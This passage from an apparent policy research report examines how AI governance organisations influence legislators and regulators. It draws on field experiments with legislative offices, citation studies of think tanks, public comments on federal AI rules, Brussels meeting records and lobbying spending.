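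These counts reflect what the experts had noticed or worried about, so they can't show which mechanism changes policy most. None of the interviewees came from industry, where people might have described much of the same activity as useful advice. Wei and colleagues accept that some of it is, since regulators need companies' technical knowledge. They treat influence as capture only when the resulting policy harms the public, and they don't try to determine which AI policies do harm.

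A philanthropist could use most of the mechanisms just as effectively. Coefficient Giving and its grantees set agendas, pay for research and know many officials socially. Under the study's definition, this can't be capture unless they are acting for industry, so the argument over Anthropic's allies matters more than it may seem. People who think the groups want rules that serve the public will see a counterweight to companies, while those who think the rules would mainly protect Anthropic will see indirect capture. Staffing records can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whom the policies would benefit.

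The remedies Wei and colleagues suggest include research funding independent of industry and more technical expertise in government. Horizon offers to supply that expertise using funding independent of industry. Congress could have the expertise without the argument over donors if it paid for its own technologists, but so far it has mostly relied on outsiders.

Industry money has taken the same forms. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Campaign for Accountability's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* (2022) found that a programme backed by Google's former chief executive had placed at least 24 fellows in government. Think tanks on the other side of the AI debate also have backers with a financial interest in it. The Searchlight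 Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, has a board member with a stake in Nvidia, according to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026). Industry also employed 85 per cent of the people who lobbied on AI in the United States in 2023, according to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues.

The comparison is a good answer to critics who object only to the safety groups' money, but not to POGO, which objects to industry money as well. Industry also isn't always less open about its funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future, the main pro-industry political committee, discloses all its donors, although it also funds a group that doesn't. The safety side's committees get money through Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors private.

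Disclosure would be easy to improve. The House could adopt the Senate's form, and both chambers could ask who funds the organisation that pays the fellow. An aide comparing two endorsements, or a reader of a newspaper investigation, could then see the common donor. To learn whether a fellow had changed a bill, they would still need someone in the office to keep the drafts and say who wrote them.

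## Field experiments with legislators and their staff

Staffing records can't show what an office would have done without its AI fellow. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives an email, a briefing or help from a researcher. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the outreach. Most such experiments with policymakers concern health, education or local government, but one was about AI.

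### How far an email gets

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which more than 7,300 US state legislative offices received emails about AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Schiff and Schiff ran it with a partner they describe only as "a leading AI think tank". Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received a short description of the organisation and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. All six versions invited the reader to a webinar that December.

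An office counted as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Stories and expert information did about equally well, as did the two framings. According to Schiff and Schiff, legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law.

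Both percentages are relative, so their practical importance depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. In a similar mailing, reported in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment from a university address. About 18.7 per cent opened the first email, 3.2 per cent clicked through to the one-page policy brief, and 16 people, or roughly one in 400, asked to talk to the researcher. If the plain AI email also had a response rate of 3.2 per cent, about 32 of every 1,000 offices would engage with it, compared with 41 for the expert version and 43 for the story.

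The comparison may also slightly overstate the effect of the story and the fact sheet. Those emails linked to something specific, while the control email linked only to an organisation's website. Some of the difference could therefore reflect curiosity about the link rather than greater interest in AI policy.

Measuring opens and clicks can also overstate an email's effect, because they don't necessarily lead to a conversation, let alone a law. In some of their emails, Purtle and colleagues included estimated costs for the legislator's own state and mentioned "economic impact" in the subject line. This raised the share of legislators who opened the first email from 18.5 to 22.8 per cent, entirely because of Democrats, but it didn't increase clicks or requests to talk. In a small pilot described in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, 20 policymakers in Canada's Northwest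 Territories received a link to a public pledge. About 35 per cent clicked on it and nobody signed, though with so few people the true signing rate could still have been as high as 14 per cent.

Every email in the Schiffs' experiment came from the same organisation, so it compared ways of using the direct route and can't show whether a better-known sender would have done better. A good story worked as well as technical expertise, which suggests that expertise gives a specialist group no special advantage in getting a first reply. Any advantage would have to come later, when an aide asks hard questions.

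### Matching researchers with congressional offices

An experiment in the US Congress tested something much closer to a working relationship. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomised 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers. The subject was child and family policy. The team at Pennsylvania State University acted as the intermediary, using a method it calls the Research-to-Policy Collaboration:

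1. A trained policy associate met an office's staff and asked what they were working on and what evidence they needed.
2. The team recruited researchers with matching expertise into a "rapid response network".
3. It trained them in how Congress works, how to write for it and what the lobbying rules allow.
4. It matched a small group of researchers with each office and ran the first meetings.
5. The researchers supplied what the office asked for, which could be a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The office could then come back with more requests.

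Offices in the control group received publicly available research summaries but not the meetings, so the trial compared personal help with written material. The control group of researchers got a standard training course on policy engagement.

Crowley's team read the bills that the offices introduced over the next six months. Of the 405 on children and families, 108 used research language, such as a reference to scientific findings or a call for a new study. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill, but 23.3 per cent more of the matched offices introduced one with research language. This figure refers to offices, so the number of such bills did not necessarily rise by 23 per cent.

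The 23.3 per cent is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, though Crowley and colleagues don't say which. They report that 65.22 per cent of offices introduced at least one such bill, which corresponds to 60 out of 92. If the two groups were about the same size, a difference in percentage points would mean roughly 35 matched offices against 25 in the control group, a gap of only about ten offices. A relative increase would mean roughly 33 against 27. Only the larger gap would be statistically significant in a simple comparison, and Crowley and Scott call the difference significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

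The team also surveyed staff. Most were legislative assistants, the same rank as many of the people Akash met in 2023. Matched offices placed 7 per cent more value on research as a way to understand issues (p = 0.04). They did not differ significantly in how much they valued it for deciding on a policy (p = 0.77) or defending a position they already held (p = 0.36). These are the conceptual, instrumental and tactical uses that Weiss distinguished, although the survey asked how much offices valued each use, not how often they used research that way.

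The trial found no effect on instrumental use, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an office to adopt a specific proposal. This doesn't prove that matching can't achieve that, because a trial with fewer than 100 offices could easily have missed a moderate effect. The categories also overlapped somewhat. One sign of conceptual use was agreement that evidence "should be used as a basis for making policy decisions", which sounds at least as much like instrumental use. And staff who had just received months of free help from researchers may have told researchers that research was valuable to be polite.

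The result on bills avoids this problem, since the team took it from public records. But a bill can contain research language and still ignore the research. For example, a clause ordering a study counts as research language even if nobody wants the findings. Crowley and Scott point to a review of 30 years of federal behavioural health bills, in which those that mentioned scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But experienced sponsors may both cite evidence and pass more bills, so citing evidence may not itself help a bill pass.

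The results for researchers are relevant to the direct route. Researchers in the control group, who had no intermediary after the training course, became significantly less engaged with policymakers during the trial. Those with an intermediary stayed engaged and learned more about the lobbying rules. This may not apply to specialist groups, though, because their staff are paid to keep contacting policymakers, while university researchers also have to teach and publish.

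Matching takes a lot of time. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot in which about 30 researchers spent 288 hours answering 79 requests from ten offices. That is 3.6 hours per request and nearly 29 hours per office, not counting time spent by the intermediary's own staff.

### Sending research to thousands of offices

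The same team later tried a cheaper method with state legislators who sat on health committees. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team randomly assigned 3,034 of them to receive research by email and 1,016 to receive nothing. Between March 2020 and March 2021, the first group got up to 75 short emails, each sent under the name of a researcher who offered to answer questions. The team chose topics that legislative staff had already been asking about.

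The legislators who got the emails published 24 per cent more social media posts that combined Covid with research language (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 48 per cent). The average rose from 1.36 such posts to 1.59 over 16 months, or about one extra post for every four legislators. About 70 per cent of legislators published no such posts. Nobody checked whether the posts described the research correctly.

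However, legislators who received the research posted 69 per cent less often about the need to create or share new knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives 31 per cent, but a ratio of 0.31 means a 69 per cent reduction.) Scott and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of fact sheets may have made existing research seem sufficient.

Each mailing also led to about two substantive contacts, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. These may be more useful to a specialist group than the posts, because they identify the few offices that want to work on the subject. The trial doesn't show what came of these contacts.

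### From information to a decision

A briefing can change what a legislator formally supports. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center that he spent a couple of years in an unnamed southern state legislature, working on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators.

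Briefings increased co-sponsorship among the legislators who received them, and some of the increase spread to legislators who shared an office with them. Scott and colleagues estimated that support rose by 60 per cent after a technical briefing. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer found that information had the most effect on bills that a legislator already leaned towards. Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy would predict this, although here the briefing changed a public position and not only how hard an office worked.

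Zelizer's results are encouraging for handoff in one respect, because he briefed legislators as someone working for their own colleagues rather than as an outside expert with a proposal. The experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of that connection, because nobody delivered the same briefings without it. Co-sponsorship is also a small commitment for a legislator, and most bills with co-sponsors never pass.

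Local government offers a stricter test of whether research changes policy, because a mayor can adopt some policies without a vote. *How Research Affects Policy* describes an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors, run with a confederation of municipalities. Mayors who learned of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes were 10 percentage points more likely to have their town send them. But the letters cost little, raise money and annoy no organised group, and AI proposals rarely have all three advantages.

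Politicians may accept expert evidence even when it doesn't suit their party. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), the political scientist Nathan Lee presented local and state policymakers in the United States with established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Democrats and some Republicans. Policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence whichever party it suited. In the Spanish experiment with municipalities, by contrast, evidence from an ideologically opposed think tank had no significant effect on what towns did. The two results are compatible if officials can accept an unwelcome finding from a neutral expert but discount even a harmless one from an opponent. However, Lee's subjects were answering a survey, where agreeing with the experts had no consequences for them.

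### Changing the name on the document

Handoff changes who presents a proposal, so the most relevant experiments are those that vary the messenger. The Spanish trial is the closest match because it compared think tanks with a research institution and measured adoption. But both of its think tanks were prominent, so it didn't test how a little-known one would fare.

Canadian experiments have tested the effect of names more directly, though they measured only credibility. Carey Doberstein found, in work with British Columbia's policy staff, that a university's name raised the credibility of a think tank's research. In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), Doberstein randomly reassigned the authorship of research summaries shown to 701 Canadian policy analysts. The results were similar, with a credibility bonus for academics and a penalty for think tanks. This is a reason for a specialist group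 with a strong academic reputation to keep its own name on the cover. But civil servants who judge summaries in a survey don't have to act on them or know the authors personally, and personal relationships with officials are supposed to be an established think tank's main advantage.

A local expert's recommendation can matter more to policymakers than better results. In *Formal Evidence*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to ask policymakers to choose between hypothetical education programmes. They would accept a programme that raised school enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most real programmes have smaller effects than that, so an expert's endorsement could outweigh the measured benefit of a typical programme. The policymakers would also accept an effect 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation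 evidence came from their own country. If the same holds for AI, a Washington or Brussels institute's endorsement may make a foreign group's proposal much more appealing, and adding evidence from the country concerned might help further.

*Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, another recent experiment, invited nearly 9,000 civil servants in Peru, India and Tanzania to receive training on a website that summarises randomised trials. The invitations varied the messenger's characteristics, but every messenger was an academic. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) instead varied features of the evidence, such as the evaluation method, sample size and location.

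No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials respond differently to the same AI proposal when it comes from a specialist group rather than an established think tank. The case for either route therefore has no direct experimental support.

### What carries over to AI proposals

Conditions have changed a lot since the Schiffs sent their emails. According to *How new issues become polarized*, states considered just over 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. By March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) described thousands of state AI bills and record spending by political committees against candidates who wanted tougher rules. Offices that had never dealt with AI were the most responsive in 2021, and hardly any such offices are left. But an office that has a bill to write needs help more urgently than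 one that is only curious.

Response rates to cold emails probably depend heavily on such timing. Akash's mass email to congressional staff in 2023 led to dozens of meetings, while Purtle's team got 16 requests to talk from thousands of state legislators. A small trial mailing should therefore give a group a better estimate of its own response rate than either of these results.

The matching trial is the best evidence that an intermediary can be useful, but its intermediary did nearly the opposite of a handoff. It asked offices what they wanted and then found researchers who could supply it, whereas a specialist group usually starts with a proposal and looks for an office that might want it. If an aide says she is working on children's use of chatbots, the Penn State method would find her a child psychologist rather than bring her a plan for reporting stolen model weights. The method might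 still help the plan indirectly, if the group helps with chatbots now and the aide calls again when model security comes up. Segerie's advice to be a "useful assistant" relies on the same effect. The trial followed bills for only six months, so it provides little evidence on whether aides do call again.

The other big difference is the opposition that AI proposals face. Fact sheets on child welfare compete mostly with other fact sheets, whereas companies that oppose chip inspections or audits of AI developers can send their own experts to the same office the next day. An experiment in which only one side communicates will tend to overstate the effect a briefing would have when both sides communicate. Zelizer's work on real bills is a partial exception, because lobbyists and colleagues could still approach the legislators he had briefed.

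The effect of information on policy also depends on the authority of the person who receives it. The mayors in Brazil could order the letters themselves, but a state legislator needs the support of a committee, two chambers (one in Nebraska) and the governor, so the same change of mind produces far less policy. In AI policy, the nearest equivalent to the mayors is an agency official who can change a form or a testing procedure without new legislation.

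### An experiment to compare the routes

An inexpensive first step would be to survey legislative staff. A specialist group and an established think tank would both approve the same two-page memo, so that either name could truthfully appear on it. Half the staff would see the memo under one name and half under the other. They would rate its credibility and say whether they would brief their boss on it. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with 80 per cent power, the researchers would need about 400 people for each name. The survey would measure the value of the think tank's name but not of its contacts.

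A follow-up experiment that emailed every US state legislator, half from the research organisation and half from the think tank, would probably be too small to detect a difference between them. The country has 7,383 state legislators, or about 3,700 for each route. The table uses the response rates from Purtle's first mailing as a baseline and adds the assumed advantage shown for the think tank.

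| Outcome | Specialist group | Think tank | Offices needed per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the email | 18.7% | 22.4% | 1,900 |
| Clicks on the proposal | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4,700 |
| Asks to talk | 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 |

Only the least interesting outcome is feasible to study. The sample sizes needed would in fact be even larger, because legislators in the same state influence each other. Purtle's team avoided this problem by giving all legislators in a state the same version, but that left only 50 units to randomise. The team calculated that an analysis accounting for randomisation by state could reliably detect only differences of more than sixfold in the odds.

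A better design would use many proposals. Specialist groups would pool their drafts and offer them to several established think tanks, which would pick those they were willing to present. For each accepted proposal, researchers would then randomly divide the states into three equal groups. The specialist group that wrote the proposal would take it to the relevant committees in the first group of states, the think tank would do so in the second, and nobody would in the third. The third group is needed to show how often states adopt such measures anyway. Randomisation should come after the think tanks have chosen, because otherwise only the handoff group would be limited to proposals good enough to attract a partner.

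With 30 accepted proposals and 50 states, there would be 1,500 combinations, or about 500 per group. This would be just about enough to detect an increase from 2 to 6 per cent in the share that lead to a bill, but not from 2 to 5 per cent. Each state would receive about 20 proposals, far fewer than the 75 emails in the Covid trial. The main difficulty would be finding enough proposals. If think tanks accepted 15 per cent of what they saw, as in the earlier illustration, the research organisations would have to offer about 200. The acceptance rate would itself be a useful result, since nobody knows it and the value of handoff depends on it.

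The organisers would have to plan for copying between states. Axios reports that Democratic state legislators share and adapt AI bill language in a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators". A proposal sent to Colorado by one route could therefore turn up in a state meant to receive no proposal. Researchers could track which version had spread by giving each route's version a harmless distinctive detail, such as a nine-day review period in one and an eleven-day period in the other. They should swap these details between routes from one proposal to the next, in case legislators prefer longer periods.

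Think tanks normally revise the proposals they adopt, so a better result for handoff could come from their edits or from their standing. To separate the two, the specialist group could present the revised text in some states. It would be harder to have the think tank present the original text, since it would rightly refuse if it had made changes because it couldn't defend the original. Researchers could therefore test the effect of the think tank's name alone only on proposals that needed little revision.

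The main outcome should be a bill, amendment or rule that contains a recognisable part of the proposal. Independent coders would judge this without knowing which route the proposal had taken, and would also record how much of it survived. Meetings and requests for help would also be worth recording, because an office that starts calling one of the organisations regularly may not introduce anything until long after the experiment ends. Lawyers would need to settle in advance how much of the outreach counted as lobbying.

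## What citations, public comments and meeting records show

Nobody has run an experiment like that, so the largest body of evidence about outside influence is the records that governments produce anyway. Researchers can count how often official documents cite a think tank, who sends comments when an agency asks for them, and who meets senior officials. Unlike the well-known cases of success, these records include many people whom officials ignored. But they measure influence only indirectly. A citation shows that someone named a source in an official document, a comment that someone tried to be heard, and a meeting that an official made time.

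### Whose documents government cites

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traces citations among about 2 million US policy documents from 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies, covering January 1998 to September 2021. Government bodies cited policy documents 81,163 times. They mostly cited one another when the cited document didn't itself cite any scientific publication. Cited documents that did cite science came most often from think tanks, ahead of other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank. Think tanks supplied close to 58 per cent of the science-citing documents that Congress cited.

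This fits the idea of think tanks as knowledge brokers and gives some support to handing them technical research about AI. But Kim and colleagues compared only three kinds of supplier, and universities as such were not one of them. Their list of think tanks is also very broad, including the Boston Consulting Group, the American Civil Liberties Union and Open Philanthropy. The finding is therefore partly about outside organisations in general, not only institutes like RAND.

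The same study measured how central each think tank was in the citation network among think tanks. One measure counted the citations each received, and another gave more weight to citations from prominent ones. Think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents scored higher on both measures, after allowing for age, revenue, location, politics and number of publications. In the model of citation counts, a share 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8 per cent more citations, and twice the revenue with about 14 per cent more.

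It is probably sensible for a specialist group to choose a partner that takes research seriously, but the centrality result is weak evidence for this because the citations come from other think tanks, not from government. Kim and colleagues also point out that influence can come through lobbying, private briefings and people changing jobs, none of which leaves a citation.

This kind of data could easily miss a handoff. If a GovAI paper gave RAND the idea for a report, and a House committee cited the report, the database would list the citation under RAND. The data also end in September 2021, before most specialist groups existed, so they can't show how those groups have done since. Neither GovAI nor CSET is on the study's list of think tanks, although the Future of Life Institute is.

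### Choosing a partner by its politics

Kim and colleagues also tested whether congressional committees cite different think tanks when control of their chamber changes. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. A figure above 1 means a committee document was more likely to cite that kind of think tank under Democratic control than under Republican control, after adjusting for the document's subject and trends over time.

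| Think tanks cited | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Non-ideological | 1.13 (not significant) | 1.17 (not significant) |
| Right-leaning | 0.80 | 1.18 (not significant) |

House committees clearly favoured think tanks aligned with the majority, whichever party held it. Kim and colleagues describe the same tendency in the Senate, but their evidence supports this only for left-leaning think tanks. The estimate for right-leaning ones is slightly in the opposite direction.

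The effect is also small in absolute terms. The size of the model's errors implies that only about 3 per cent of House documents cited any left-leaning think tank. An odds ratio of 1.51 raises that share to about 4.5 per cent.

Some of this shift may come from changes in who testifies rather than in what committee staff read. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) uses the same source of documents and notes that committee records include hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements. A think tank fellow who cites her own institute in her statement could therefore appear in the data as a committee citing the institute. The majority party invites most of the witnesses, so a change of majority would change the citations even if staff read the same material as before. An invitation to testify is still valuable to a group that wants its proposal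 heard, but it differs from a committee consulting a report on its own initiative.

For a handoff, these results slightly favour a partner aligned with the House majority if the proposal needs action soon. If it will take several years, a non-ideological partner looks safer, because the next election could make that alignment a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues put RAND and CNAS in the non-ideological group, but the estimate for that group is imprecise. It is consistent with anything from almost no change to odds about 30 per cent higher under Democrats.

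A non-ideological partner may also reach more think tanks. Left-leaning and right-leaning institutes cited their own side about five times as often as the opposite side. When both the citing and the cited document used science, each side cited its own less and non-ideological institutes such as RAND more, but did not necessarily cite the other side more. So a technical report from RAND might reach institutes on both the left and the right.

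The political labels are too crude for choosing a partner. Kim and colleagues assigned them using organisations' positions on bills from 2005 to 2016, membership of a conservative network, and keywords in mission statements. This method labels the American Enterprise Institute non-ideological, though most people in Washington regard it as conservative, and labels the Rocky Mountain Institute, which promotes clean energy, right-leaning. A specialist group would learn more by asking a few committee aides from each party which institutes they trust.

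### The research each party cites

A change of majority affects both how much research a committee cites and whose research it cites. Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 committee documents and 191,118 documents from ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year Congress.

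The parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers had citations from both parties, against the 12 to 13 per cent that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Many papers had just one citation, so they couldn't have had one from each. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, the overlap was 31 per cent, still far below the expected 59 per cent.

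Different priorities explain part of the gap, but it persists when the two sides write about the same policy. Furnas and colleagues give the example of two think tank papers on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. Only one of the 62 research papers they cited appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited work on who gains and loses income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost entirely work on jobs.

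The same could happen to a proposal for reporting stolen AI models. A conservative institute might want evidence on Chinese espionage, and a progressive one evidence on how companies hide security failures. To interest both, a specialist group would need to research both questions or write two versions of its paper.

In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at the papers that both sides cite. Think tank documents that used at least one such paper received 36.9 per cent more citations in policy documents than similar ones that used only one side's research. The difference was 65 per cent for right-leaning think tanks and about 26 per cent for left-leaning ones. This might seem a reason for AI researchers to build their proposals on such shared research.

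There are probably very few shared papers to build on. In computer science, Furnas and Wang found only 20 to 25 per cent as many as they would expect by chance, one of the lowest figures for any field. Shared papers also tend to be older and are less often preprints (papers released before peer review), whereas much AI governance research is only a few years old and first appears as a preprint. These results are correlations, so shared papers may simply be better, or belong to subjects that more people write about.

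Members of Congress don't need to have read the same research to agree on a bill, since they can support it for reasons unrelated to research. The Chip Security Act drew on a young and specialised literature, yet it had four sponsors from each party and passed its House committee unanimously.

### Evidence in comments on federal AI policy

Public comments are the most open direct route to government. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a written response, even without contacts at the agency.

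Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments from 40 dockets, the files in which agencies keep the papers on a proposed rule or request. They started with 13,698 comments on AI policy at ten federal agencies and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, unusable files and comments shorter than two pages. They used language models to extract the citations and checked samples by hand. They included only dockets to which the government had responded, for example with guidance or a report, so requests that received no such response are missing.

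The first two columns of figures below are rates relative to business comments of the same length. The last column is the share of the cited research that came from the commenter's own organisation.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40% |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 16% |
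| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | not reported |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, mostly to websites, while a civil society comment of the same length contained about nine. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence against one fear about regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm agencies with technical information through public comments. They add that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying and testimony.

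Tran and colleagues summarise earlier research, much of it by Susan Webb Yackee, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If they have that influence while citing less evidence than any other kind of organisation, citation counts are a poor way to predict who will persuade an agency, and the table should not be read as a ranking of influence. A company can also state facts about its own product that nobody else knows, and an official may find those more useful than a dozen references.

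A small number of organisations cite their own work repeatedly. More than half of the 779 commenters that Tran and colleagues analysed for self-citation cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 averaged about 55 each, compared with 2.3 for the rest. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so frequent self-citation is not limited to industry.

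Tran and colleagues see a risk that these few organisations could narrow the evidence that reaches regulators. Self-citation by specialist groups has a more innocent explanation. A group that has written a 40-page paper on chip security will cite it when an agency asks about chip security, because the comment is how the paper reaches the agency. Self-citation is then partly a sign that an organisation is using the direct route. Organisations that comment on many dockets will also have more self-citations.

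Preprints made up 42 per cent of the citations to research articles. The raw share ranged from 26 per cent for trade associations to 51 per cent for civil society, but these gaps were not significant once Tran and colleagues allowed for comment length and differences between individual organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. Officials therefore receive a lot of AI research before anyone has formally reviewed it, which makes the sender's reputation matter more.

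These comments can't show whether specialist groups or established think tanks do better, because the six categories don't separate them. Tran and colleagues categorised organisations using federal industry codes, which describe their main activity. IAPS and CNAS would probably both count as civil society, alongside consumer groups and charities. CSET would probably count as a university, because the method classifies a unit by its parent organisation. The civil society figure of 2.3 could therefore come mainly from specialist groups, from established think tanks, or from neither.

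The way sources were classified creates a similar problem. Websites were the largest category of evidence, and Tran and colleagues note that this category can include technical reports as well as company blogs. A careful report that IAPS published only on its own site could count as a website even though a hasty preprint would count as research.

Somebody could fix much of this with little effort by reclassifying the commenters by hand. Putting specialist groups and think tanks in separate categories would make it easy to count how often a think tank's comment cites a specialist group's work. That would measure the weakest form of handoff across 40 decisions, including those where the agency ignored every commenter.

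Even then, the comments would reveal little about export controls, where specialist groups have been especially active. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), agencies don't have to take public comments on rules involving "a military or foreign affairs function". The Commerce Department can issue export rules first and ask for comments later. The October 2022 chip controls, for example, took effect before the comment deadline, so anyone who influenced the original text must have done so privately.

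### Responses that change nothing

A mention in a final rule does not show that a group's comment influenced it, because agencies have legal reasons to mention comments they have no intention of following. Levin (2025) explains that US courts long treated an agency's failure to respond to comments as relevant to whether its rule was "arbitrary and capricious". About a decade ago the Supreme Court went further and described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty. A lawyer defending a rule in court will therefore want to point to a thorough reply.

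The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report his finding that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love concluded that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves legally while keeping their freedom to decide.

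At that average rate, if an agency cites a group's comment nine times, about three of the citations will come with a change, though the group may not have caused all three. Love's finding also complicates the case for handoff, because an established think tank's name might get a proposal a respectful mention in the final rule without making the agency more likely to adopt it.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording without changing the policy succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded much less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change of policy, as one would expect if agencies write the replies with judges in mind.

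The 42 per cent is a share of issues and Love's one-third is a share of citations, so the figures don't conflict. Both suggest that a specialist group should use comments for narrow corrections. If Commerce proposed a rule on stolen AI models, the group would have a fair chance of getting a clearer definition of attempted theft. It would have a much smaller chance of shortening a reporting deadline from ten days to three, and would need to raise that change before the agency published its proposal.

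### Meetings in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outside organisations in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Access was especially valuable that year because the EU was negotiating most of its rules for general-purpose AI models.

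These figures cover only part of the contact. In 2023 the Commission published the meetings of commissioners, their cabinets and the heads of its departments, but not those of the more junior officials who write first drafts and may be easier for a specialist group to reach. Since January 2025 the publication rule has covered managers at every level, so later counts will tend to be higher even if access has not increased.

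Corporate Europe Observatory and a similar German group, LobbyControl, more recently counted 146 high-level Commission meetings with large technology companies and their associations in the first half of 2025. Their count covers all subjects, so it can't show whether the balance on AI has changed since 2023.

Industry's seven-to-one advantage in meetings doesn't imply an equal advantage in influence. The companies didn't all want the same thing, and the final AI Act still imposed duties on model developers. But extra meetings do help, because a company with ten can send its lawyers to one and its engineers to the next, and come back when the text changes, while a group with only one has to cover everything in it.

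Meeting counts also don't capture handoff. If a researcher at a specialist group briefs a Brussels think tank on a proposal, and the think tank later raises it with a commissioner's cabinet, the record will show one meeting with the think tank. It won't show where the proposal came from or how long it was discussed.

### Lobbying money in Washington

In American lobbying reports, organisations have to state how much they spent each quarter and which subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to divide the money between subjects or name the officials they contacted. A company that spends $1 million lobbying on tax and makes one call about AI will therefore appear in a list of organisations that lobby on AI, with the whole $1 million beside its name.

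Even so, lobbying on AI has clearly grown. OpenSecrets, which compiles these reports, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though Meta's total covered child safety, competition and much else besides AI.

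Handing proposals to established think tanks can't close the spending gap between AI governance research organisations and Meta. Meta's lobbying spending was more than twice GovAI's total spending in 2025. Matching it would take 26 charities, each spending the $1 million maximum under the fixed lobbying limit.

Spending totals also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic has supported some AI safety rules that other developers opposed, so adding its $3 million to Meta's $26 million would combine money sometimes spent on conflicting goals. A specialist group might find a company useful on a particular bill, but it would risk looking like the company's ally.

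Civil society groups had so little access in Brussels that one active organisation could have made a noticeable difference. They had 12 senior meetings on AI in 2023, or one a month, while industry had seven times as many. A think tank that already knew the relevant cabinets and arranged one more each month would have halved industry's advantage to three and a half to one.
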